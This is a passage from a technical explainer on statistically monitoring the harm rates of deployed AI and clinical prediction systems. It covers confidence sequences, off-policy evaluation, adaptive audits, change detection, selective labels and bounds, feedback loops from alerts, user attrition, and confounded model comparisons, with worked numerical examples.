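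In return, the team can stop whenever it likes. A team that stops at its first harm, on request 10, would report a rate of 10%. The confidence sequence at that point runs from 0.04% to 55%, a wide range because one harm reveals little about the rate. The team can even go back and report the interval from the day the record looked best, because the guarantee covers every day at once. The guarantee also holds when traffic is assigned adaptively, even by deterministic rules such as UCB1, and it doesn't require propensities. However, the version's harm probability must stay the same on each request it handles, so the guarantee can fail if the system starts sending that version harder requests.

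A vendor that runs a confidence sequence for each of ten versions and reports the best-looking one needs a further correction, because it has ten chances to be wrong. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error rate among the ten versions, which raises the evidence threshold from 20 to 200.

### Monitoring a policy that nobody has run

An operator may want this kind of running evidence about a proposed policy before putting it into use. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, combine betting with inverse propensity weighting. Let $w_i$ be the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity. If the target policy's harm rate is $v$, the weighted outcome $w_iY_i$ has mean $v$. In its simplest form, the evidence against $v$ is therefore

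$$K_t(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(w_iY_i - v)\big),$$

where the analyst chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ from earlier data and keeps it small enough that no factor can be negative. If $v$ is the true rate, each factor has an expected value of 1, so $K_t(v)$ is a martingale. The values of $v$ whose evidence stays below the threshold form the confidence sequence.

In the hand-off example, the true harm rate would be 1.4% if the system answered every request. Suppose the operator tests the hypothesis that this rate is 1%, with a stake of 0.04. A harm on a hard request has a weight of 10 and multiplies the evidence by 1.40. A harm on an easy request has a weight of 1.11 and multiplies it by 1.04. Every other request, including a hand-off, multiplies it by 0.9996. With the expected 10 hard harms and 36 easy ones in 10,000 requests, the evidence reaches only 2.5. Reaching 20 would take about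 32,000 requests.

An upper limit on harm matters more for safety than a lower limit, but it is harder to obtain. The simple method weights harmless outcomes, which is much noisier than weighting harms, as it is with plain IPW. Karampatziakis and colleagues add a second bet, based on the fact that the weights average 1. Combining the two bets lets the analyst bet directly that harms are few, which avoids most of that noise. In their simulations, the full method came close to its stated error rate, while the method without the second bet was needlessly cautious.

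Their guarantee assumes a fixed logging policy. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend it to logging policies that learn, by using each step's propensity. Their method also doesn't require knowing the largest possible weight. In one of their examples, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a few high-risk patients with probability 1/1000. Nearly all the weights are 5, so an interval that allowed for a weight of 1,000 throughout would be far too wide. Their interval depends on the observed variance instead. A model that predicts outcomes can narrow it further in long runs, but it widens the interval early on. The method can't evaluate a policy from UCB logs, because UCB chooses actions deterministically, which violates positivity.

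Harm rates may also change during monitoring. Let $\nu_i$ be the target policy's harm rate at step $i$. Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct confidence sequences for the average so far,

$$\tilde\nu_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\nu_i,$$

with no limit on how the individual rates vary. This takes a different martingale, because the evidence in a product of bets depends on the whole sequence of rates and not only on their average. When they changed the rate abruptly at step 1,000 of a simulation, the intervals designed for a constant rate stopped covering the true average, and the new ones kept covering it.

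The method requires that the system's actions have no effect on later situations or outcomes, a condition that coding agents often break. When they do, the intervals still cover an average, but that average depends on the actions the old policy happened to take. The intervals therefore no longer show what would have happened if the new policy had been used from the start.

Karampatziakis and colleagues apply their method to "gated deployment", in which a new policy stays in reserve until logged data show that it beats the current one. They tested this on two classifiers of handwritten digits, the newer of which was correct about 17 percentage points more often. At a 1% error rate, the off-policy test needed 657 examples from the old classifier's log to approve the new one, while a live test that split traffic between them needed 440. The off-policy test did not require any user to rely on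 an unproven policy. If the new policy had been worse, the live test would have exposed 220 cases to it.

### Audits that search for failures

Monitoring waits for harms to occur, while an audit goes looking for them. An auditor typically examines 10 to 50 cases, chooses each one in the light of earlier results, and stops when satisfied. Zhou and colleagues ask what such an audit can prove, and set up two opposed hypotheses:

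- **The model's hypothesis:** in every subgroup that makes up at least a set share of cases, such as 5%, the system's average score meets a minimum standard.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a set budget of cases, the auditor's strategy will home in on subgroups that fail the standard.

Rejecting the first null hypothesis means the audit has found a failure, and rejecting the second means the system has passed this particular audit. Both tests use e-processes, so the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which cases to check or when to stop.

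Twenty cases can be enough if failures are common in the subgroup the auditor finds. Suppose the standard is 85% accuracy and the auditor finds a subgroup with 60% accuracy. If the auditor bets on 60%, each error multiplies the evidence by 2.7 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.71. The evidence then reaches 20 after about 19 cases on average. Detecting a harm rate of 3% instead of 1% took about 260 cases, so small audits detect frequent errors much better than rare harms.

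Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated scores that made the system weak at chemistry. An auditor that already knew the weak area could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases. Auditors that had to find the weak area needed more cases, but did much better than those with a fixed sampling plan, which often passed the flawed system. Each pass was formally correct because the plan had failed to find the weakness, but a reader could easily mistake it for proof that the system was sound.

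They then audited a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor started with no information about each category's accuracy and learned to concentrate on the weak ones. Among methods without that prior information, the best version of the test needed the fewest cases.

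Such an audit can't estimate average performance because it deliberately over-samples difficult cases. An auditor who drew equally from the three worst categories would record 65% agreement, even though overall agreement is 88%. Reweighting could correct this if every case had a known, nonzero probability of selection, but an auditor who follows hunches doesn't have those probabilities.

A system takes longer to pass an audit than to fail one. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, no valid test can pass a system more often than the test's error rate allows, because an auditor who is about to find a failure can have the same record as one who never will. Even after the budget runs out, a pass shows that the system is sound in general only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup.

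### Detecting a change

A confidence sequence for the average harm rate so far reacts slowly when a system gets worse. If an assistant has a harm rate of 1% for 100,000 requests and 5% for the next 10,000, its average over the whole period is only 1.36%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer two ways to monitor for deterioration. The simpler one raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit for live harm exceeds the upper limit from a pre-release test by more than a chosen tolerance. If the test gave an upper limit of 1.2% and the tolerance is 0.5 points, the alarm is raised once the live lower limit passes 1.7%. Small or harmless changes in users or tasks don't trigger it. The other method starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does, so a long safe history can't hide a recent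 decline. Because it runs so many tests, it guarantees a long average time between false alarms rather than a small chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay in detecting a change is shorter when the increase in harm is larger.

Another approach tests for any unexpected change in a model's errors. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares each new error with a reference set and calculates the fraction of errors at least as large, called a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nobody can make money on average by betting on them. One simple bet multiplies the evidence of change by 1.4 when the p-value is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9. If errors become unusually large, low p-values become common and the accumulated evidence,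 called a conformal test martingale, grows.

The basic version also raises alarms about harmless changes. For example, a hospital might start using its sepsis predictor on more young adults, who are well represented in the training data and easy to assess. WATCH estimates how the mix of patients has changed and reweights the reference set to match, so this shift causes no alarm. It still raises an alarm if the new patients are too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work, or if a new microbe changes the risk for patients who look the same as before. A second martingale, which monitors only the patients' characteristics, helps tell these two causes apart.

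In tests on three datasets where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Both methods limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. However, they test for different things, and an alarm from WATCH shows that the pattern of errors has changed but doesn't measure how much harm has increased.

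Early versions of WATCH said that its weighted p-values were always independent under the hypothesis being tested, but Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. They added the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. An adaptive system that reacts specifically to its most recent harm would break this condition. The paper's practical tests are unaffected because they assume independent data.

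### The price of knowing the current rate

Detecting a change is easier than knowing today's harm rates. In *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sahu and Wells (2026) study a system that must keep an up-to-date interval for the difference between each version and a reference version. They point out that a valid stopping rule doesn't help if the data are out of date. The system must therefore keep sampling every version, including those that look worse.

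They work out the least this can cost in regret, measured here in extra harms. Besides the usual cost of learning which version is best, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the extra cost is proportional to

$$\frac{K}{w^2}\left[1+\left(\frac{L}{w}\right)^{1/\beta}\right].$$

$K$ is the number of versions, $w$ is the width of the intervals, and $L$ and $\beta$ limit how fast the rates can drift. With $\beta = 1$, a rate can change only at a limited speed and by at most $L$ over the whole run. Results become too old to use after roughly a fraction $w/L$ of the run, so the system needs about $1 + L/w$ fresh rounds of sampling, each with about $1/w^2$ requests per version. Halving the width multiplies the number of requests by four if the rates are constant and by up to eight if they drift. The system needs these requests even if the same version is best throughout.

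In one simulation, Sahu and Wells compared three versions over 300,000 rounds, with $L = 0.05$. Their basic sampling rule reserves 14,820 of those rounds for measurement when intervals are 40 percentage points wide, and 131,856 (44%) when they are 20 points wide. Estimating harm rates requires much narrower intervals. At a width of one point, the rule needs about two million requests per version in each of four blocks, even without drift.

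That rule allows for the most variable outcomes possible, but rare harms vary much less. A variant of the method stops sampling early when its forecasts are accurate. For a harm rate near 1% and a width of one percentage point, this reduces the main term in the sample size from about 10,000 to about 200, before constants and logarithmic factors. Both methods require the drift limit in advance. Sahu and Wells prove that a system with low regret can't safely learn this limit from the data, because it rarely samples the worse versions and so can't rule out a brief change in them.

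### Valid intervals around the wrong number

Martingale methods correct for when and how a team collects and checks its data, but they do not correct for the choice of question or for errors in the recorded outcomes. If the hand-off assistant receives 100,000 requests, a confidence sequence for its harm rate per answer will typically lie within about 0.1 percentage points of 0.62%. That range excludes 1.4%, the harm rate if the assistant answered every request, and more data would only narrow the interval around 0.62%.

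Faulty labels similarly bias the estimate. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful, but the grader catches only 40% of the harms. The logged rate will be about 0.8%. After 10,000 answers and 80 recorded harms, the upper limit of the confidence sequence described earlier is about 1.1%, so the sequence excludes the true rate. False alarms bias the estimate upward. If the true rate is 0.5% and the same grader also flags 1% of harmless answers, the sequence will settle near 1.2%.

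Reporting delays can also distort the evidence. Users may report a harm within days, but the absence of a report is reassuring only after a month. If a team adds each outcome as it arrives, it will see the harms first, and its evidence will triple with each one before any harmless cases can reduce it. If it instead counts unreported cases as harmless from the first day, it will understate the harm. The team can avoid both errors by giving every request the same waiting period and then adding outcomes in the order the requests arrived, though any alarm will come later.

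Until the true outcomes are known, an operator can monitor only inputs and other indirect signs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such signs on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before anyone learned which were fraudulent. The signs revealed every simulated shift that changed the transactions' recorded features, but none that changed only the link between those features and fraud.

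## When the system's choice hides or changes the outcome

Suppose the hand-off assistant now sends every hard request to a person. It still receives 8,000 easy requests and 2,000 hard ones, and its answers to easy requests still cause harm 0.5% of the time. The log no longer contains answers to hard requests, so positivity fails and reweighting can't recover their harm rate. The harm rate from answering everything would be 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4% if answers to hard requests never caused harm, and 20.4% if they always did. The log is equally consistent with every rate in that range.

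### Bounds on an unrecorded harm rate

Ranges like this are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Let $D$ be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it hands the request off, and let $Y^*$ be 1 if an answer would cause harm. Then

$$P(Y^*=1) = P(Y^*=1, D=1) + P(D=0)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid D=0).$$

We can estimate every term from the log except the last probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The range of possible harm rates therefore has width $P(D=0)$, the share of requests with no recorded outcome. More data would make the estimates of the two ends more precise but would not bring them closer together.

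The assistant also hands off 10% of easy requests, and the 20-point range depends on the assumption that these are no riskier than the easy requests it answers. Without that assumption, 2,800 outcomes are missing instead of 2,000, and the range is 0.36% to 28.36%.

An analyst can narrow the range only by assuming something about the hard requests:

| Assumption about answers to hard requests | Harm rate from answering everything |
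|---|---|
| None | 0.4% to 20.4% |
| At least as risky as answers to easy ones | 0.5% to 20.4% |
| Harmful at most 10% of the time | 0.4% to 2.4% |
| Both of the above | 0.5% to 2.4% |
| Exactly as risky as answers to easy ones | 0.5% |

The bound depends mostly on the 10% cap, which has to come from outside the log, for example from a graded test on hard questions. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) caution in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* that researchers often choose such limits ad hoc and that the resulting bounds can be too loose in practice.

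The last row gives a single number, but it is about a third of the 1.4% in the original example. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results only under two assumptions. The first is positivity, which this log lacks. The second is that missing outcomes resemble recorded ones once the analyst accounts for recorded features.

A smaller policy change gives a narrower range of possible harm rates. If the operator plans to answer every easy request and a random one in twenty of the hard ones, the log lacks data on only 1% of traffic, and the harm rate must lie between 0.4% and 1.4%. If the operator can accept 1.4%, it can make the change without further assumptions. The 100 hard requests that the assistant then answers will provide the missing data.

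### Outcomes recorded for only one decision

The same gap appears whenever people decide which cases go forward. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named it in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that detention hides whether the defendant would have committed another crime, the other outcome bail risk tools try to predict.

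A log of human decisions can test an algorithm that is more cautious than the people who made them, but not one that accepts cases they refused. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the algorithm rejected someone whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed which of them was right. When the algorithm approved someone whom the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

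Lakkaraju and colleagues use this asymmetry in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants. The analyst has the algorithm detain the 20 of those 90 that it rates as riskiest, which leaves 70 with known outcomes. The analyst then compares failures among these 70 with failures among the defendants released by a stricter judge, who releases 70 in 100. The comparison is fair if both judges receive similar defendants, even if the judges noticed things that nobody wrote down. Contraction can't show what would happen if the algorithm released more than 90 in 100, and the lenient judge's decisions still partly determine who is among the 70.

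Contraction cannot be used for a type of case that no decision-maker ever accepts, because there are no outcomes to observe. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, observe that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the data record everything relevant. They propose using agreement among experts as evidence: if experts consistently reject a type of case, the analyst fills in the missing outcomes as bad ones. For the assistant, this would mean assuming that answering a request would be harmful if every reviewer would hand it off. That is cautious, but if the experts share a mistaken belief, the filled-in data will appear to confirm it.

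### When differences between decision-makers help

Suppose an operator randomly assigns each hard request to one of two gates, which decide whether the assistant may answer. Gate A lets through 80 of every 100 hard requests, and one answer causes harm. Gate B lets through 70, and four cause harm. Because assignment is random, both gates receive requests with the same underlying risk. Gate A's record implies that between 1% and 21% of hard requests would end in harm if answered, and gate B's implies between 4% and 34%. The rate must fall within both ranges, so it lies between 4% and 21%.

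Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove the general version. If every hidden case has a harm probability between $a$ and $b$, the harm rate lies between

$$\max_z \mathbb{E}[DY + a(1-D) \mid Z=z] \quad\text{and}\quad \min_z \mathbb{E}[DY + b(1-D) \mid Z=z],$$

where $Z$ is the decision-maker, $Y$ is the recorded outcome, and $DY$ counts as zero when there is no outcome. Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ gives the ranges for the two gates. No method can narrow the result without more assumptions, because every value inside it fits the data.

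D'Amour describes the same logic in work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on bail decisions. Their bounds on an untried algorithm combine the good outcomes from one arm of a randomised trial with the bad outcomes from the other. This gives a tighter bound than contraction, which relies only on the most lenient decision-maker. Their work also shows that the trial can compare its two arms exactly, even though neither arm's full error rate is known. The share of applicants who would default is the same in both arms, so it cancels out of the difference. If wrongly refusing a good applicant costs $\ell$ times as much as approving a bad one, then

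$$\Delta\text{cost} = (1+\ell)\,\Delta\text{failure rate} - \ell\,\Delta\text{approval rate},$$

where the failure rate is the share of all applicants who receive a loan and default. Suppose a new rule raises approvals from 60% to 70% and failures from 6% to 7%. If both errors cost the same, the new rule makes 8 fewer errors per 100 applicants, whatever the true default rate.

An exact harm rate for all cases needs a stronger assumption. Chen and colleagues give the formula

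$$P(Y^*=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY, Z)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z)},$$

applied separately to each type of case. With two gates, it is the difference in recorded harms divided by the difference in answers. Say a strict gate lets through 50 of every 100 hard requests with 1 harm, and a lenient one lets through 90 with 3.6. The extra 40 answers bring 2.6 extra harms, so the formula gives 6.5%. This is right for all hard requests if the extra 40 are typical of them. If both gates let the safest requests through first, 6.5% is only the harm rate of the middle group, which is riskier than the 50 that both gates allow and safer than the 10 that neither does. The bounds, 3.6% to 13.6%, hold either way.

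Chen and colleagues list three situations in which the formula works. In the first, the data record everything needed to predict the outcome. In the second, the unrecorded factors that affect the decision are independent of those that affect the outcome. In the third, unrecorded factors add the same amount to the probability of acceptance for every decision-maker. Chen and colleagues consider the general condition too strong for many real applications.

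They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of the applications these officers refused, and trained classifiers on the rest. Reweighting by recorded features did about as well as no correction. The method based on bounds predicted repayment more accurately than the one based on the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption held, perhaps because a ratio of covariances is hard to estimate. The experiment measured the accuracy of new classifiers, so it doesn't show how well either approach would estimate a harm rate.

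This method doesn't work if the decision-makers are all equally strict. Ten copies of a gate with the same threshold reveal no more than one copy, and if every gate blocks a certain kind of request, the harm rate for those requests stays unknown. The method also fails if managers send the hardest cases to particular reviewers, or if reviewers affect the outcome in some other way. For example, a lenient reviewer who also edits the assistant's answers would make the approved cases look safer than they are.

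### Alerts that prevent what they predict

An alert can change the outcome that gets recorded, whereas a hand-off leaves the outcome missing. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop septic shock under standard care. Doctors give early treatment to 80 of the 100, chosen without regard to their risk, and it prevents three-quarters of the cases among them. Only 24 of the flagged patients then develop septic shock, so the model appears to be right 24% of the time instead of 60%. A more effective treatment would make the model appear even less accurate.

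*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines how to monitor such a model. Its motivating example is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced deaths in hospital and led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Clinicians' willingness to engage with TREWS alerts depended on their earlier experience with the system, so the effect of an alert can change over time even if the model stays the same.

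Monitoring only untreated patients, whose outcomes the alert hasn't changed, can still give a misleading picture of the model's performance, because the mix of untreated patients depends on how far doctors trust the model. Suppose half of all patients have a predicted risk of 90% and half 50%, the predictions are exactly right, and the hospital counts a prediction above 70% as a "yes". These yes-or-no predictions are wrong for 10% of the high-risk half and 50% of the others, or 30% overall. If doctors then start treating 80% of the high-risk patients, the error rate among the untreated rises to 43%, although the model is no worse. In a similar simulation, Feng and colleagues increased doctors' reliance on the model after 200 patients. A standard monitor of the overall error rate then raised far too many false alarms.

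Inverse propensity weighting could correct the mix if the hospital knew each patient's probability of treatment. Feng and colleagues doubt that it could, because it is hard to predict how doctors' trust will change. And if doctors treat nearly every patient with a high predicted risk, the few they don't treat get very large weights.

### Two conditions for valid monitoring

Feng and colleagues instead monitor how often the event occurs at each level of predicted risk. In the example, 90% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 90% still have the event, no matter how many patients at that risk level doctors treat. The approach is valid under either of two conditions.

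One requirement is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. If doctors also use other information, such as a blood test, the analyst can compare patients who match on that too, if the data include it.

The other condition, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to act on information that nobody records. Let $\hat f_t(X_t)$ be the model's prediction for patient $t$, $Y_t(0)$ the outcome without extra treatment, and $A_t=0$ the decision not to treat. For each level of predicted risk $q$, the gap

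$$\mathbb{E}[Y_t(0)\mid \hat f_t(X_t)=q] - \mathbb{E}[Y_t(0)\mid \hat f_t(X_t)=q, A_t=0] = h(q)$$

must stay the same over time. Say 30% of patients with a certain prediction would have the event, but doctors recognise and treat some of the sickest, so only 25% of the untreated do. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 35%, the rate for everyone must have risen to 40%. The monitor can therefore detect a change of ten percentage points without knowing the true level. It still can't supply the harm rate itself.

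Under either condition, a patient's outcome must also be independent of earlier patients' data, given the prediction. A hospital that keeps retraining its model therefore has to use separate patients for retraining and for monitoring.

### The sequential procedure

Feng and colleagues' monitor is a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. With a logistic model of risk, it works as follows:

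1. Use an initial group of $m$ untreated patients to estimate how the event rate depends on the prediction.
2. For each new untreated patient $i$, calculate the expected risk $\hat p_i$ from earlier patients only.
3. Multiply the surprise, $Y_i-\hat p_i$, by the patient's predictors $Z_i$, which include the model's prediction.
4. Add up these scores from every possible starting point $t'$ and keep the largest total:

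$$C(t) = \max_{m<t'\le t}\Big\|\sum_{i=t'}^{t}(Y_i-\hat p_i)\,Z_i\Big\|.$$

5. Simulate many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed, and set the alarm limit so that only a planned share of them would have crossed it by now.

The procedure calculates $\hat p_i$ from earlier patients only, which preserves the martingale structure, and recalculates the limit as patients arrive to account for changes in who goes untreated. Unlike a confidence sequence, it covers only a monitoring period fixed in advance, and its guarantee is approximate. In simulations, the false alarm rate exceeded the 10% target when the initial group was small and approached 10% as the group grew.

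The false alarm guarantee doesn't require positivity, but the ability to detect a problem depends on it. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the model, doctors who treated patients in proportion to predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone above 50% and nearly no one below. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, greater trust in the model delayed detection substantially, because few of those patients' untreated outcomes could still be observed. When the change also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

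Feng and colleagues also simulated a change in how doctors used unrecorded information, which breaks the constant-bias condition. They designed the change to mask the model's decline. When the change and the decline happened at the same moment, the monitor's power to detect the decline fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues think this worst case is unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model had begun to fail.

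Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large shift, it postponed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a small shift, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs, often because the model had recovered before enough evidence accumulated. But in a stable population, a retrained model built from decision trees set off alarms in 19% of runs instead of 10%, because its predicted risks were slightly wrong.

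### Nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues then applied the procedure to records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. After using 200 patients to set up the monitor, they began monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a false alarm rate of 20%.

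The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. Feng and colleagues offer three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. The change in drug practice could have altered which patients went untreated, in which case the monitor would have detected a change in selection rather than in risk.

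In another run, the model retrained after every ten observations, using 40% of the data and leaving 60% for monitoring. The monitor raised no alarm. The model's ability to rank patients by risk, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because monitoring in this one began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change. Both runs used old records, and no doctor had seen the model's predictions, so the case tested the monitor on real patients but not on a model that affects the outcomes it predicts.

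### Choosing what to monitor

A follow-up study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), examines which measure of performance a hospital should monitor. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After the prediction, a doctor may schedule a follow-up appointment. The researchers considered three standards: the average accuracy of the model's "yes" and "no" predictions, the same accuracy within chosen subgroups, and a rule that predicted risks must not be overconfident for any subgroup. They tested each standard with ordinary clinical data and with randomised appointments, and added a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment.

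The simulations covered twelve kinds of deterioration, each starting at patient 500. The naive monitor was fastest when risk rose for everyone, but partly because the model had already looked worse from the day doctors started acting on it. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that accounted for treatment, those checking for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect a problem. They don't divide by treatment probabilities, so a few heavily weighted patients can't dominate the result.

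Randomising appointments helped only when the deterioration affected patients with follow-up, which doctors scheduled less often. When it affected patients without follow-up, randomisation slowed detection by moving some of them into the follow-up group. Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence check a reasonable choice for this hospital, and it worked nearly as well with ordinary clinical data as with randomised data. With ordinary data, however, the check assumes that doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information, which the hospital can't verify from the same data.

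### A worst case for people missing from the data

Sometimes the people in a dataset differ from the wider population in ways that the analyst only partly knows. Liu and colleagues' 2026 bound is for this situation. Suppose income and disability both affect who attends a hospital. The analyst knows the income distribution of the whole population, but sees each person's disability status only for the hospital's own patients. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on a patient, meaning any non-negative measure of error, its average loss in the whole population is at most

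$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}[\,w \cdot \phi \cdot \ell\,].$$

The weight $w$ corrects for income, as in ordinary reweighting. If people on low incomes make up 40% of the population but 20% of the sample, each one in the sample counts twice. The factor $\phi$ allows for the worst case on disability. Among patients at the same income level, it is the frequency of a patient's features and outcome in the disability group where they are most common, divided by their overall frequency. If those frequencies are 15% and 10%, that patient's loss counts one and a half times. The factor is never below one, so the bound tends to be cautious.

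It requires attendance to depend only on the identified factors, and every kind of person in the population to have some chance of appearing in the sample. It therefore can't help with an assistant that never answers hard requests. The analyst also has to work out which unmeasured factors matter. Liu and colleagues provide a method that uses only population averages and variances.

The bound was tested on simulated data and on deliberately biased samples from the records of 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme. The prediction tasks were chosen so that the bias made a substantial difference. The bound was at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 90% of the simulated cases and 97% of the All of Us cases. For the best standard correction, the figures were 50% and 82%. Small samples and strong selection could push the bound below the true loss, because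 they left some kinds of people out of the sample entirely.

Liu and colleagues tested the bound under real selection bias, using data from emergency patients at a single US hospital to predict performance in the All of Us population. The bound came close to the true loss for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where they could check it. They also calculated a bound for deaths in hospital, but had no population data to check it against.

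### Users who leave after being harmed

Harm can determine who stays in the data. Feng and colleagues (2023) list this among the biases a hospital should consider, since patients may leave because of an algorithm's use or its performance. They do not measure it, so the following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a chatbot harms 500 of its 10,000 users. By the time the operator sends a survey, 60% of the harmed users have left, along with 10% of the others. That leaves 200 harmed users among 8,750. Even if everyone who remains answers truthfully, the survey will show a harm rate of 2.3% instead of 5%.

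The operator knows that 1,250 people left, so it can calculate Manski bounds. The rate is 2% if none of them were harmed and 14.5% if all of them were. Contacting a random 200 of those who left would narrow this range. If all 200 replied, about 48 would report harm, and the combined estimate would be 5% with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Any who didn't reply would widen the range again.

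Departures can also create a false trend. Suppose 10% of users are vulnerable and face a 20% risk of harm each month, while the rest face 1%. The harm rate in the first month is 2.9%. If everyone who is harmed leaves and nobody new joins, the rate falls to 1.7% by the sixth month, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The operator could count all the harm only by following everyone who started in the first month, including those who left.

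The bias reverses if harm makes people more likely to stay. Users who have become dependent on a chatbot may stay longer than others, and a survey of current users would overstate how common dependence is among everyone who has used the chatbot.

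## Comparing models when users or routers choose which one answers

Users distort the record of a single chatbot by leaving or staying. When several models are available, users also choose which one to ask, and that choice depends on the task. In the March edition of its regular study of how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) reports that users of its chat app picked Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. For every extra $10 an hour that workers are paid for a task, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points in the chat app and 2.8 points among customers who connect their own software to Claude.

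Routers also choose between models, often sending difficult requests to stronger ones. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that query difficulty, user type and routing strategy can all confound comparisons based on the resulting logs. A confounder affects both which model answers and how good the answer is.

### A better model with a worse record

Suppose the hand-off assistant now passes requests to a stronger model instead of a person. The assistant still answers 90% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones itself. The stronger model causes harm half as often as the assistant on each type.

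| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: requests answered | 7,200 | 200 | 7,400 |
| Assistant: harms | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Assistant: harm rate | 0.5% | 5% | 0.62% |
| Stronger model: requests answered | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Stronger model: harms | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| Stronger model: harm rate | 0.25% | 2.5% | 1.81% |

The stronger model is safer on both easy and hard requests, but its overall harm rate is about three times the assistant's because hard requests make up 69% of its work and under 3% of the assistant's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. To correct for the difference, the analyst applies each model's easy and hard harm rates to the same 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard requests. The assistant would cause 140 harms (1.4%) and the stronger model 70 (0.7%). Inverse propensity weighting, which divides the harms observed on each kind of request by the share of those requests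 the model received, also gives 70 for the stronger model (2/0.1 + 45/0.9).

This works only if both models receive similar hard requests. If the router sends the riskiest hard requests to the stronger model, the 2.5% overestimates that model's harm rate on hard requests in general.

### When an unrecorded trait drives the choice

A user's skill can affect both the choice of model and the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. The paper counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had succeeded and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate skill or above in 28–33%. The comparison is between sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and the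 same broad type of user.

Ordinary logs don't record users' skill. Claude inferred it from the transcripts, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well might therefore have made its user look more skilled, so the true gap could be smaller.

Even so, a gap of this size could badly distort a comparison. Suppose models A and B are identical, and half the users are novices who succeed 15% of the time while the other half are experienced users who succeed 30% of the time. Experienced users choose A 80% of the time, and novices choose it 20% of the time. A's logged success rate is then 27% and B's is 18%, although either model would have a rate of 22.5% if everyone used it. If B were five points better for both groups, its logged rate would be 23%, still four points below A's.

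Reweighting by recorded features can't fix this. Among requests that look alike in the log, users choose each model half the time, so every outcome gets a weight of 2 and the comparison doesn't change. The correct weights would depend on skill. In general, if $e_a(U)$ is the probability that a user with unrecorded trait $U$ picks model $a$, and $m_a(U)$ is that user's success rate with it, the reweighted estimate has a bias of

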